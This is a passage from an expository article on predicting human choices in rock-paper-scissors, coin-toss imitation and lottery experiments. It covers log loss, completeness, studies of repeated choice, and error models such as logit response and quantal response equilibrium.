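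What accuracy leaves out is how confident the forecast was. Log loss takes this into account by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the move that actually happened:

log loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of moves, p₁ is the probability the forecast gave to the first move played, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. A forecast that gives one third to each move in rock-paper-scissors always scores ln 3, or about 1.099.

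A deterministic rule, read strictly, gives probability 0 to every move but one. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single mistake makes the log loss infinite. Even Tagiew's bargaining algorithms, which made 17 mistakes in 371 replies, would have an infinite log loss.

The solution is to attach the rule's success rate to its predictions. For Tagiew's rock-paper-scissors rule, this means giving 0.4315 to the move it names and about 0.284 to each of the others. The log loss is then

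−(0.4315 × ln 0.4315 + 0.5685 × ln 0.284) ≈ 1.078

This log loss is 0.021 below the score for equal probabilities. Dividing by ln 2 converts the improvement to 0.03 bits per move, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Perfect prediction would improve the score by 1.58 bits, so the rule gets only 2% of the way from guessing to perfection by log loss, compared with about 15% by accuracy. The best of the 45 algorithms would improve the score by about 0.05 bits if it gave its success rate as its confidence in every prediction, though it might do better with a different confidence for each history.

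Too much confidence in the rule quickly cancels out its benefit. Giving 90% to the move it predicts and 5% to each of the others would still be 43.15% accurate, but the log loss would be 1.749, much worse than predicting without the rule.

The bargaining predictions do far better. With 95.4% confidence in each prediction, their log loss would be 0.27 bits per reply, compared with 1 bit for treating acceptance and refusal as equally likely. In a game like this, a deterministic rule loses little by leaving out the probabilities, unless someone needs to know how often it will fail.

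### Programs that output probabilities

Much larger datasets are now available. Erik Brockbank and Ed Vul have studied people playing against each other and against computers. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, they had people play 300 rounds against each other and found strong evidence that players exploited patterns in their opponents' moves. So some patterns are obvious enough for an opponent to notice during play.

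In a 2024 experiment, 411 people played against 15 computer opponents and made 129,087 choices. Some opponents spent 90% of rounds following a simple habit, such as playing the move that would have beaten the person's last one. Others tracked the person's habits to predict their next move, then played the move that would beat it. According to *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, people readily exploited simple patterns, such as an opponent that consistently played rock after paper, but struggled to detect more complex ones.

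In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used these data to search for a model of human play. Their tool, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to write a short program, then repeatedly scores the program and has the model improve it. Programs scored well if they gave high probabilities to choices not used to fit them and if their code was easy for people to understand. Like Tagiew, Wang and colleagues wanted the data to determine the form of the model, but their programs output a probability for each of the three gestures, whereas Tagiew's functions output a single gesture.

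The best program for the human data clearly outperformed a standard model of how people learn in repeated games. It fitted the data about as well as a neural network, which can represent almost any pattern but is very hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues then picked the simplest program that scored almost as well as the best. It keeps a table of how well each gesture has done after each of the nine possible combinations of the players' last gestures, giving more weight to recent results. It also tracks how often the opponent has played each gesture and includes a tendency to repeat its own last move. The program updates all these numbers by fixed arithmetic after every round, and chance enters only when it turns them into probabilities. The program therefore contains much of what Tagiew hoped to find, including a rule that connects the history to the next choice, but that rule gives only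 a probability for each gesture.

The program describes an average person, and Wang and colleagues present it as a hypothesis about how people choose. It was also fitted to people playing against computers, most of which followed patterns that a player could exploit. A player who notices that an opponent plays rock after paper will keep responding in the same way until it stops working, which makes the player easier to predict. People may be harder to predict when their opponent hides such patterns.

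Wang and colleagues also applied this method to four language models from Google and OpenAI, which played the same opponents as people did. Three of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, won more often than people did. The programs that best described these three tracked what the opponent tended to play after particular earlier moves, while the program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played each gesture overall. The program found for people predicted the language models less well than the programs found for those models, and the reverse was also true, so a program that predicts people well does not necessarily predict other players well.

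### How much of the predictable part do models capture?

A model that predicts badly may be a bad model, or the inputs may contain too little information for any model to do better. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, measure the difference with a quantity they call completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

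A model that predicts no better than the baseline has a completeness of 0, and one that predicts as well as the inputs allow has a completeness of 1, even if it is often wrong.

The lowest achievable error is usually hard to find. Kleinberg and colleagues chose a problem simple enough to find it. They asked people online to imitate eight tosses of a fair coin, over and over, with 30 seconds for each set of eight. After removing people who kept repeating the same sequence, they had 21,975 sequences from 471 people. The problem was to predict the eighth toss from the first seven.

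Seven tosses can come out in only 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there were about 170 examples of each. Kleinberg and colleagues could count how often heads had followed each sequence and use that frequency as the forecast. With enough data, no other forecast based on the same seven tosses can do better.

They compared this table with two well-known models from behavioural economics. In Matthew Rabin's 2002 model, people act as if they draw heads and tails from an urn without putting them back, so each head makes another less likely until somebody refills the urn. In Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos's 2010 model, every earlier toss pushes the next one towards the opposite side, and recent tosses push hardest:

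p(heads) = 0.5 − α × (s₁ + δs₂ + δ²s₃ + …)

Here s₁ is +1 if the last toss was heads and −1 if it was tails, s₂ does the same for the toss before it, and so on. The parameter α is the strength of the push, and δ determines how quickly it fades. For example, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the probability of heads after two heads in a row is 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 42.5%.

Kleinberg and colleagues scored forecasts by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). A constant forecast of one half scores 0.25. They also trained decision trees, which forecast through a series of simple questions about a sequence, such as how long its last streak is.

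| Forecast of the eighth toss | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.2500 | 0% |
| Rabin's model | 0.2494 | 10% |
| Rabin and Vayanos's model | 0.2492 | 13% |
| Decision tree with two parameters | 0.2477 | 38% |
| Decision tree without this limit | 0.2443 | 93% |
| Table of all 128 histories | 0.2439 | 100% |

On a second task, telling people's sequences from a computer's, the better of the two economic models explained 15% of the predictable pattern. The decision trees used features psychologists already knew about, such as the number of heads and the length of streaks, so the models' main shortcoming seems to be how they combine these features.

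There was also little to predict, since even the full table reduced the error by only 0.0061. This limits how far its forecasts can be from one half. A deterministic model could therefore be complete in this setting, in the sense that it always names the likelier side, and still be right at most about 58% of the time. The strongest pattern after three tosses was that heads followed tails-heads-tails 60% of the time.

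This limit applies to a spectator who knows only seven tosses. The table pools all 471 people, so a spectator who also knew who had produced a sequence, and what else that person had produced, could probably predict better.

Habits also vary from one experiment to another. In the new data, heads followed three tails 52% of the time, but in Rapoport and Budescu's 1997 experiment it was 70%. Predicting that people would break a streak would have worked well in the 1997 experiment but hardly better than chance in the new data. The table made from the new data still improved on guessing when Kleinberg and colleagues applied it to longer sequences, to a coin with different labels and to another laboratory's results.

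They also studied 29,864 sequences of six rock-paper-scissors throws by Facebook users in 2007. Rock made up 37% of throws and scissors 29%, so always predicting rock is more accurate than guessing at random. These players repeated throws slightly more often than chance would produce, whereas people imitating coin tosses switch too often. Rabin and Vayanos's model, adjusted to allow for repetition, had a completeness of only 6% when predicting the sixth throw and 11% when telling real sequences from random ones.

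The Facebook players were also much harder to predict than Tagiew's students. For this game, Kleinberg and colleagues measured error as the distance between the forecast probabilities and the actual throw. Forecasting equal probabilities gives an error of 0.8165, and a table of all 243 possible histories of five throws reduced it to 0.8129. Tagiew's one-line rule, turned into a probability forecast using its success rate, would have an error of about 0.802 on his own data, a reduction four times as large. His ten students may have been unusually predictable, and he measured the rule's success on the same decisions that produced it. But the Facebook table used only a player's own throws, so if Tagiew's rule really describes a response to the opponent's last gesture, the table left out the most useful input.

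## Would the same person choose the same way again?

Even complete tables of histories predicted people's imitation coin tosses and rock-paper-scissors throws only slightly better than guessing. The unpredicted variation could be chance, or it could depend on something the tables left out. The most direct test is to give the same person the same problem again and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose a researcher's model treats a large set of gambles as alike, and a person accepts 70% of them. If chance decides every answer independently, asking about the same gamble twice will produce different answers 42% of the time: 0.7 × 0.3 for a yes followed by a no, plus 0.3 × 0.7 for the reverse. In general, if p is the probability of a yes,

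p(different answers) = 2p(1 − p)

But the person may be following a fixed rule that the model doesn't include, such as refusing any gamble that could lose more than a dollar. The possible loss is the same when the question is repeated, so the two answers will always agree. Cases in between are also possible, as they are in a group of people who each have their own probability of choosing A. The further the rate of disagreement falls below 42%, the more the choice depends on details of the question that the model ignores.

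This test is hard to run in a game, because the second round has a different history from the first and the opponent may have changed too. Most researchers therefore use choices between gambles, with no opponent, and often keep the results secret until the end so that people have nothing to learn from.

### The early experiments

Psychologists expected people to contradict themselves long before economists did. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how Louis Leon Thurstone asked people in the 1920s to compare pairs of stimuli, such as two lights, and found that their judgements fluctuated. He ranked one light as brighter if the person picked it more than half the time. Expected utility theory, which economists were adopting in the 1940s, assumes instead that people choose the gamble with the highest average utility (a number for how much an outcome is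 worth to them), and that anyone who prefers A to B will choose A every time.

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee combined the two approaches in an experiment at Harvard in 1949, which they published in 1951. They repeatedly offered people bets on a version of poker played with dice. A player who accepted rolled five dice and won a stated prize if the roll beat the hand on a card, or lost five cents if it didn't. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) reports that fourteen people finished the experiment, and that Mosteller and Nogee considered a person indifferent to a bet if that person accepted it half the time.

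This made it possible to calculate utilities. Let not playing have a utility of 0 and losing five cents a utility of −1. If a bet wins one time in three, and somebody accepts it half the time when the prize is 12 cents, then

0 = ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × u(12 cents)

so 12 cents has a utility of 2 for this person. (The numbers are invented.) The method measures a fixed scale of values, but it works only because people's answers vary.

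Amos Tversky reported a similar pattern in 1969. According to *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), he presented ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and many people did not always choose the same gamble from a given pair. In a passage quoted by Regenwetter and Dana, Tversky attributed this to "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process" and suggested defining preference in terms of probabilities.

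Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked subjects the same 100 questions on two separate occasions to test whether more general theories describe choices better than expected utility theory. When a subject's two answers to a question differ, a theory that predicts a single choice can't fit both, so comparing the theories also requires an assumption about where the variation comes from.

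### Three explanations

Agranov and Ortoleva divide the explanations into three groups. In the first, people always choose what they like best at that moment, but their preferences shift with their mood, what they are thinking about and how they see the question. Harsanyi's players, whose private bonuses change from round to round, belong to this group.

In the second, preferences are stable but people make errors when they evaluate the options. The best-known example is the drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it clearly favours one option:

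X(t) = X(t − 1) + α × (u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t)

In a drift-diffusion model, a person adds up evidence about options A and B, starting from zero. At each moment they add a random disturbance and a fixed amount that favours the better option. The fixed amount is smaller when the options are closer in value. They choose A if the total rises above a threshold, and B if it falls below the negative of that threshold. With a threshold of 5 and disturbances of typical size 1, they choose A about three-quarters of the time if the fixed amount is 0.1 in favour of A, and more than 95% of the time if it is 0.3. So when two options are close in value, people should take longer to decide and more often choose differently when asked again.

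The third explanation, which Mark Machina put forward in 1985, is that people vary their choices on purpose. They might do this out of caution. Suppose someone can't decide how to weigh risks and judges every option by its lowest valuation. A is worth $10 on one valuation and $4 on another, and B is worth $4 on the first and $10 on the second. Either option alone could be worth only $4. A coin toss between them is worth more than $4 on both valuations, so this person would rather toss the coin.

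The timing of the changes can help separate shifting preferences from errors. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, presented each problem twice in each of 30 sessions and estimated every person's preferences and error rates separately. Suppose a person's preference stays the same within a session, but each answer has a 10% chance of being an error. Two answers from the same session will then differ 18% of the time. Two answers from different sessions will also differ 18% of the time if the preference never changes, but 38% of the time if the person prefers A in 80% of sessions and B in the rest.

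### Asking three times in a row

If people vary their answers on purpose, they should do it even when they know they are answering the same question again. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question offered a choice between two lotteries, each with four equally likely prizes in tokens worth five cents. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. In one easy question, the first paid 23, 23, 30 or 30 and the second paid 5, 5, 5 or 31.

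In the first part, the repeats came far apart and without warning, and 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Later the students answered each question three times in a row, knowing that they would, and 71% still changed at least one answer. Nearly all the changes were in the hard questions. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so the students couldn't be paid for a combination of lotteries. Choosing one lottery twice and the other once gave them a two-thirds chance of playing the first if that question was selected.

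The 71% figure makes people look less consistent than they were. Someone with only a 10% chance of picking their less favoured lottery each time would have a 72% chance of changing at least one answer across four hard questions asked three times each. The results for single questions are more informative. When a hard question was asked three times in a row, between 33% and 48% of the students changed their answer.

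Other evidence suggests that many students changed their answers deliberately. Students could sometimes pay one token to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Of those who changed their answers in the second part, 79% gave reasons, when asked, that independent readers classified as deliberate, usually hedging or diversifying. The students took a median of seven seconds to answer a hard question the first time and two seconds for each immediate repeat, which is about the time it takes to move the mouse. In a separate experiment with prizes ten times as large, 13 of 26 students changed their answer to the one question they got.

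The test assumes that people's preferences don't shift between immediate repeats and that people don't re-evaluate the lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that without this assumption their choice data can't rule out the first explanation, because a new random influence could affect each answer. Preferences that changed every two seconds would be strange, and they wouldn't explain why most of these students said they had varied their answers on purpose. But people can invent reasons afterwards, and the students earned nothing for giving their true reasons.

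### Twenty choices on one screen

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, removed the delay altogether. Their 84 participants made the same choice twenty times on a single screen, knowing that only one of the twenty could count for payment. Anyone who made fewer than 18 identical choices counted as mixing. There were four kinds of problem:

- a choice between two bets, one of which was plainly worse
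- a choice between a risky bet and a certain $15
- matching pennies against earlier players, with the proportions of their moves known
- games against other people in the room.

Of the participants, 52% mixed in all four and 17% mixed in none. In matching pennies against people in the room, 69% mixed both before and after receiving a clue, correct 55% of the time, about an opponent's move. A player who was exactly indifferent before the clue should have preferred one option after it, so indifference can't explain mixing both times.

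Mixing cost people money when one bet was worse. In one problem, the better bet paid $25 with probability 0.8 and $5 otherwise, while the worse bet paid $25 with probability 0.2 and $5 otherwise. People who mixed chose the better bet 15.5 times out of 20 on average, which reduced their expected payment from $21 to about $18.30.

Agranov and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the mixing. The gambler's fallacy could make people switch bets from one draw to the next, but a new group mixed just as much when a single draw decided all twenty bets. Another group made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. In problems with a plainly worse bet, 41% of this group mixed, compared with 64% in the original experiment, so some of that mixing was probably a mistake. The share who mixed between a risky bet and a certain $15 didn't change significantly.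 An online group read a sentence in red saying that choosing the same bet every time would do the researchers a favour. They mixed as much as people who hadn't seen it.

How people spread twenty choices is a poor predictor of what they will do with only one. At the end of the one-at-a-time experiment, the same people made each choice once, and between 91% and 99% picked the better bet, depending on the problem. In the previous round, with all twenty choices on one screen again, 45% of them had mixed their choices in at least one of these problems. A deterministic model that always predicts the better bet would be very accurate for the single choice, even though many of these people like to mix.

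### Close calls

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomise when they have an obvious opportunity. They dispute that this explains why people change their answers when asked the same question again later. In their view, this happens because people are close to indifferent between the options, which the brain evaluates imprecisely.

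They began by reanalysing Agranov and Ortoleva's data. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that differences in expected utility explained little once they accounted for whether a question was hard or easy. But the average prizes differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. The labels "hard" and "easy" therefore contained most of the information about how close the options were, and the data could not separate difficulty from closeness. Students had also given the same answer to all three of the widely spaced repeats more than 78% of the time.

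To cover the range between hard and easy choices, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs. Each student saw every pair four times, in random order. The researchers used each student's answers to 20 other pairs to estimate how much that student valued different prizes. The students were inconsistent in 19% of cases, and they changed their answers more often when the two lotteries were closer in estimated value.

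The students then saw each pair once more and could choose any mixture of the two lotteries by filling an urn with four balls, for example three for one lottery and one for the other. A draw from the urn would decide which lottery they played. The students chose a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. They had earlier chosen the two lotteries in the same proportions in only 15% of these cases.

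An exact match is a demanding test, because someone who randomises with the right probabilities will often not match them exactly in four choices. For example, a person who chooses one lottery with probability ¾ will choose it exactly three times out of four only 42% of the time. The next table compares the 945 cases with what we would expect if people had randomised independently with the probabilities they later asked for.

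| | Expected from independent randomising | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier choices in the requested proportions | 41% | 15% |
| Same lottery all four times | 25% | 61% |

Even with this allowance, the earlier choices don't look like attempts to carry out the mixtures. In most cases where students asked for a mixture, they had previously chosen the same lottery every time. Inconsistency and requests for mixtures tended to occur for the same pairs, but both could occur because the lotteries were close.

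In another experiment, 221 online participants chose inconsistently in 32% of cases when they had no coin to toss. When they could let a coin decide, they used it 12% of the time if it was free and 4.5% of the time if they had to pay. Three-quarters never paid for a coin toss.

Closeness in value doesn't fully explain inconsistent choices either. One pair offered 98 tokens for sure or 103 for sure. The difference is smaller than in some of the hard pairs, but the choice doesn't require weighing up risks, and only 4 of the 103 students in Zurich were inconsistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that models which add noise directly to the value of each option wrongly predict many errors here. Models in which a person's attitude to risk varies do not, because 103 tokens are better than 98 whatever that attitude is.

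They also argue that closeness can explain the results of Agranov, Healy and Nielsen. Some people may choose more noisily than others, or be closer to indifference in many kinds of problem, which would make them appear to like mixing. This is plausible for choices between a risky bet and a certain $15, but much less so when one bet is plainly worse. When people chose only once between the bets with chances of 80% and 20%, 98% picked the better one. If each of twenty choices had an independent 2% chance of error, fewer than one person in a hundred would make the three errors needed to count as mixing. Yet an estimated 19% to 38% of the online participants who had read the request not to mix did mix in this problem.

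The two sides' experiments are compatible because participants do different tasks in them. Many people vary their answers when they can see all the repeats of a question together. When a question returns after an interval, their answers change mainly if they find the options almost equally attractive, and a wish to randomise explains little of that change.

### How much does the question determine?

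People change their answers in close calls, but that doesn't show how much of the variation is random. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) tried to measure the random part with the reversal calculation. In their game, students chose between two slot machines, one of which paid more on average. The researchers set the first four plays, so they controlled what each student knew before the first free choice. Sometimes students had one free choice, and sometimes they had six, which made it more worthwhile to explore the machine they knew less about.

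Wang and Wilson used every set of four opening plays twice, several minutes apart and with the same payouts, without telling the students. They analysed the first free choice of 65 students, who saw an average of about 65 such pairs. If the opening plays determined the choice, students would never change their answer. If all the unexplained variation was new each time, they would change it at a rate of 2p(1 − p), calculated separately for each difference in payouts. The actual rate was clearly between the two.

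To divide up the variation, Wang and Wilson used a model in which students choose the machine on the right if this sum is positive:

ΔQ = ΔR + A × ΔI + b + n_det + n_ran

ΔR is the difference between the machines' average payouts so far, A × ΔI is a bonus for the machine the student knows less about, and b represents a preference for one side. The last two terms, n_det and n_ran, are the noise. By assumption, n_det is the same both times a student sees the same opening plays, and n_ran is new each time. For example, if a student were drawn to a machine because its most recent payout was high, that influence would be part of n_det, since the average in ΔR doesn't capture it.

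Wang and Wilson estimate that n_det accounts for 14% of the variance of the noise, which leaves 86% for n_ran. They describe 14% as a lower bound on the deterministic share and 86% as an upper bound on the random share, because n_ran includes everything that differed between the two occasions, whether or not it was random. Students may have looked at the screen differently, scratched their noses or remembered something from the previous game. Any of these could have determined the choice without being part of the opening plays.

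The 14% is an estimate with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%, so "at least 14%" is more precise than the data allow. The estimate is probably too low. When Wang and Wilson tested their method on simulated players, it recovered only about 68% of the true standard deviation of n_det but got that of n_ran almost exactly right. If the method underestimates n_det by the same proportion for real students, the deterministic share is about 26%.

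The other 86% is a share of what remains after the model has accounted for payouts, information and side preference, so it doesn't mean that 86% of choices are random. Together, these factors make many choices easy to predict. The deterministic part of the noise matters most when they cancel out and the model gives each machine a probability of one half. If the noise follows a bell curve, a deterministic share of 14% means that students would give the same answer twice about 55% of the time in these cases, compared with 50% if all the noise were new. With a share of 26%, they would do so about 58% of the time. Seeing a student's previous answer to the same problem would therefore only slightly improve an observer's prediction of the next one in these cases.

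Both kinds of noise increased by a similar proportion when students had six free choices instead of one. Wang and Wilson suggest that students gave less weight to the payouts when they had more time to explore. In their model, this has the same effect as increasing both kinds of noise, because only the size of the payout difference relative to the noise matters. The amount of noise in a person's choices therefore varies with the situation, and a model fitted in one situation may give the wrong probabilities in another.

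### Noise in the brain

Some of the variation that doesn't repeat probably comes from the brain. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues draw on many experiments in which people compare the lengths of lines, the brightness of lights or the number of dots in a moving cloud. The closer the two quantities are, the more errors people make and the longer they take. Research on the brain suggests this happens because neural computations are noisy, which can easily hide a small difference. The drift diffusion model describes the same process, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think the brain evaluates lotteries in much the same way.

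Wang and Wilson cite research on perceptual decisions which suggests that much of the variability arises when people combine pieces of evidence into a conclusion, rather than from the senses or from pressing the wrong key. That would fit their own result, since it is harder to work out the best choice when there are six choices left to plan. But a poor shortcut in the brain can also cause errors without any random process, and if the shortcut depends only on the question, it will produce the same error every time.

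Some activity that looks like neural noise is a response to the stimulus. Wang and Wilson mention recordings from area MT, a part of the brain that processes visual motion. When researchers repeated exactly the same pattern of randomly moving dots, the cells' activity rose and fell in much the same way each time. A researcher who recorded only the general direction of the dots would have mistaken these changes for noise.

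### A person can't be reset

A person who answers the same question twice is in a different state the second time. They have made other choices since, may be more tired or bored, and have already answered the question once. Any of these differences could change their answer, even if nobody measured it.

People who remember their first answer may also repeat it to be consistent. In Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' experiment with 221 people, 90% said they noticed that some pairs were repeated, and 84% of those said they tried to answer consistently. Their choices would probably have varied more if they hadn't noticed. Wang and Wilson made repeats harder to recognise by mixing them in with more than a hundred similar games, but this also left more time between repeats for a person's state to change.

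Someone who secretly used a pseudo-random generator to say yes 70% of the time would also change their answers about 42% of the time. A generator can start again from the same seed, but researchers cannot return a person to the state they were in when they first saw the question.

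## How do stochastic models of games build in error?

A model of choice needs a way to handle variation it can't explain, since nobody can return a person to exactly the same state and ask again. Most stochastic models of games combine a deterministic core, which specifies the best choice or the one a certain line of reasoning would lead to, with an assumption about how people depart from it. That assumption can change both what a model predicts and which core seems to be right, though the core usually gets more attention.

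### Trembles, logit response and random preferences

The simplest assumption is a constant chance of a slip, which game theorists call a tremble. If A is better than B, then

p(A) = 1 − ε and p(B) = ε

whatever is at stake. With ε = 0.1, a person gives up a dollar as often as a cent.

People often fail to choose the best response to their own beliefs. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, had 100 students play eight games with three actions each. Before choosing, each student ranked the possible outcomes and estimated how many of ten opponents would take each action, and these answers stayed on the screen. Yet only 54% of choices were best responses to the student's stated beliefs, compared with 33% for random choice. Students made mistakes less often when the mistakes would have lowered their payoff more.

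Logit response includes this pattern. If π_A and π_B are the expected payoffs of two options, then

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(π_A − π_B)))

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the person tosses a coin, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. With payoffs in cents and λ = 0.05, the person picks the better option 62% of the time if it is worth 10 cents more, 92% if it is worth 50 cents more and 99% if it is worth a dollar more. When there are more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to e^(λπ).

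The same formula follows if each option's payoff has a random disturbance added to it, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that the disturbance may be a miscalculation or something the person cares about that the researcher can't see. In the second case the person makes no error, like Harsanyi's players with their private bonuses.

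A random-preference model puts the randomness inside the core. Each time someone chooses, they draw a set of preferences (an attitude to risk, for example) and pick the option that best satisfies them. They never take an option that is worse under every set of preferences they might draw, so they would never have chosen 98 tokens over 103 in the Zurich experiment.

### The error model can decide which theory wins

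Loomes (2005), in *Modelling the Stochastic Component of Behaviour in Experiments*, argues that researchers have probably given too little thought to how they model randomness, which may be crucial for deciding which hypothesis the data favour. A standard pair of problems shows how this can happen:

- Problem 1: $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $40
- Problem 2: a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $40.

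Problem 2 is Problem 1 with every chance of winning divided by four. According to expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the $30 option in one problem should prefer it in the other. Suppose that 80% of people choose it in Problem 1. If everyone has the same underlying preferences and errors follow the stated rule, expected utility theory predicts the following for Problem 2:

| Added assumption | Share choosing the $30 option in Problem 2 |
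|---|---|
| Trembles | 80% |
| Random preferences (which vary by draw) | 80% |
| Logit response | 59% |

The logit prediction is lower because dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes Problem 2 a closer call. If 59% of people did choose the $30 option, a researcher who assumed trembles would reject expected utility theory, and one who assumed logit response would find that it fitted perfectly. (If only 30% chose it, the theory would fail under all three assumptions.)

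Leaving out error altogether can be worse. In *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024) simulated people who choose between lotteries by comparing average payoffs but misperceive the prizes, which ranged from 0 to 100. They then tested eight deterministic models on 50 choices and picked the one with the most correct predictions. They picked the right model in 97% of simulations when the typical misperception was 5, in 70% when it was 20, and in 41% when it was 50. Some of the models picked instead ignore probabilities entirely.

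The results were worse for simulated people who used maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. With a typical misperception of 20, the right model came first only half the time.

Maximin is a heuristic, a simple rule with no adjustable parameters, and researchers usually treat such rules as deterministic. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig would keep the rule and add error to it. Suppose one lottery pays $10 or $40 and another pays $15 or $20. Maximin picks the second because its worst outcome is $5 better. A tremble would reverse this choice at a fixed rate, while logit response would make the error rate depend on the $5 difference. A person could also make a mistake at an earlier step, such as overlooking the $10 and treating $40 as the first lottery's worst outcome, and then confidently choose the wrong lottery.

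Spiliopoulos and Hertwig recommend the logit version over trembles where possible, because a tremble gives the same error rate for easy and hard choices. They accept that a deterministic heuristic may be adequate if prediction is the only goal, since it can predict behaviour before anyone has collected data.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, one player's errors change what is best for the others. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) accounts for this by including error-prone responses in an equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players usually choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they have correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, errors included.

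The lopsided game shows how to find one. The row player gets 320 cents if row chooses top and column chooses left, and the other payoffs are all 40 or 80. In the ordinary equilibrium, row players choose top half the time and column players choose left one time in eight. Let p again be the probability of top and q the probability of left. Top is worth 320q − 40 cents more than bottom, and left is worth 40 − 80p cents more than right. Putting these differences into the logit formula gives

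p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(320q − 40)))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(40 − 80p)))

These equations can be solved by trial and error, though not by rearranging them. With λ = 0.05, a first guess of p = 0.80 gives q = 0.231 in the second equation. Putting this q into the first equation gives p = 0.846, so the guess was too low. A guess of 0.82 leads to q = 0.218 and p = 0.815, so it was slightly too high. With p = 0.818, q is 0.219 and the first equation gives 0.818 again. At these values, each player's behaviour is a logit response to the other's.

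Row players therefore choose top 82% of the time. Column players' errors make left more common than one in eight, so row players would earn about 30 cents more from top than from bottom. Column players would earn about 25 cents more from right than from left, and they choose right 78% of the time. The large prize now affects the behaviour of the player who can win it, as most people would expect.

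| Precision λ (per cent of a dollar) | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 52% | 12.5% |
| No error (mixed equilibrium) | 50% | 12.5% |

Adding noise to the ordinary equilibrium can move choices away from an even split. Row players choose top 50% of the time in that equilibrium. As noise increases from zero, their share of top rises to a maximum of about 85%, at a precision near 0.03, then falls back to 50% as it increases further. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a quantal response equilibrium always exists, and that with logit errors it approaches an ordinary equilibrium as the errors vanish.

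### What people did in the lopsided game

The lopsided game comes from Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). Students played three versions once each, with 25 people in each role. The versions differed only in the row player's payoff when row chose top and column chose left.

| Row's payoff for top and left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
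|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The column players came fairly close to equilibrium in all three versions, but the row players did so only when the game was symmetrical. Goeree and Holt conclude that the mixed equilibrium seems to work "only by coincidence". The effect is less dramatic in repeated play, but practice doesn't remove it. They cite experiments by Jack Ochs on a similar game, in which row players still chose top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

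Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of these departures correctly, but it underestimates their size when both roles have the same precision. In the 320-cent game it never gives top a probability above 85%. If the true probability were 85%, 24 or more of 25 row players would choose top about one time in eleven, so the gap could be chance. The gap in the 44-cent game is harder to explain that way. The model never gives top less than about 35% there, but only two of the 25 row players chose it. Even at 35%, a result that low would occur in only about one in 400 experiments.

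Goeree and Holt found an even larger reversal in a game called the traveler's dilemma. Two players each name an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who named the higher one also pays a penalty to the other. Each player would earn the most by naming one cent less than the opponent, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 180, regardless of the size of the penalty. Almost 80% of players named 180 when the penalty was 180 cents, but about the same share named 300 when it was 5 cents.

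If one player names 300, the other gains 179 cents by naming 299 instead of 300 when the penalty is high, but only 4 cents when it is low. Under logit response, players will often miss a gain of 4 cents. Players who expect others to miss it have less reason to name a low amount themselves, so small errors can push everyone's choices far from equilibrium.

### Limited reasoning

Level-k models keep the assumption that players best respond to their beliefs but drop the assumption that those beliefs are correct. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Apart from level 0 and ties, the model is deterministic once a player's level is known. A researcher who knows only the share of players at each level must still forecast with probabilities.

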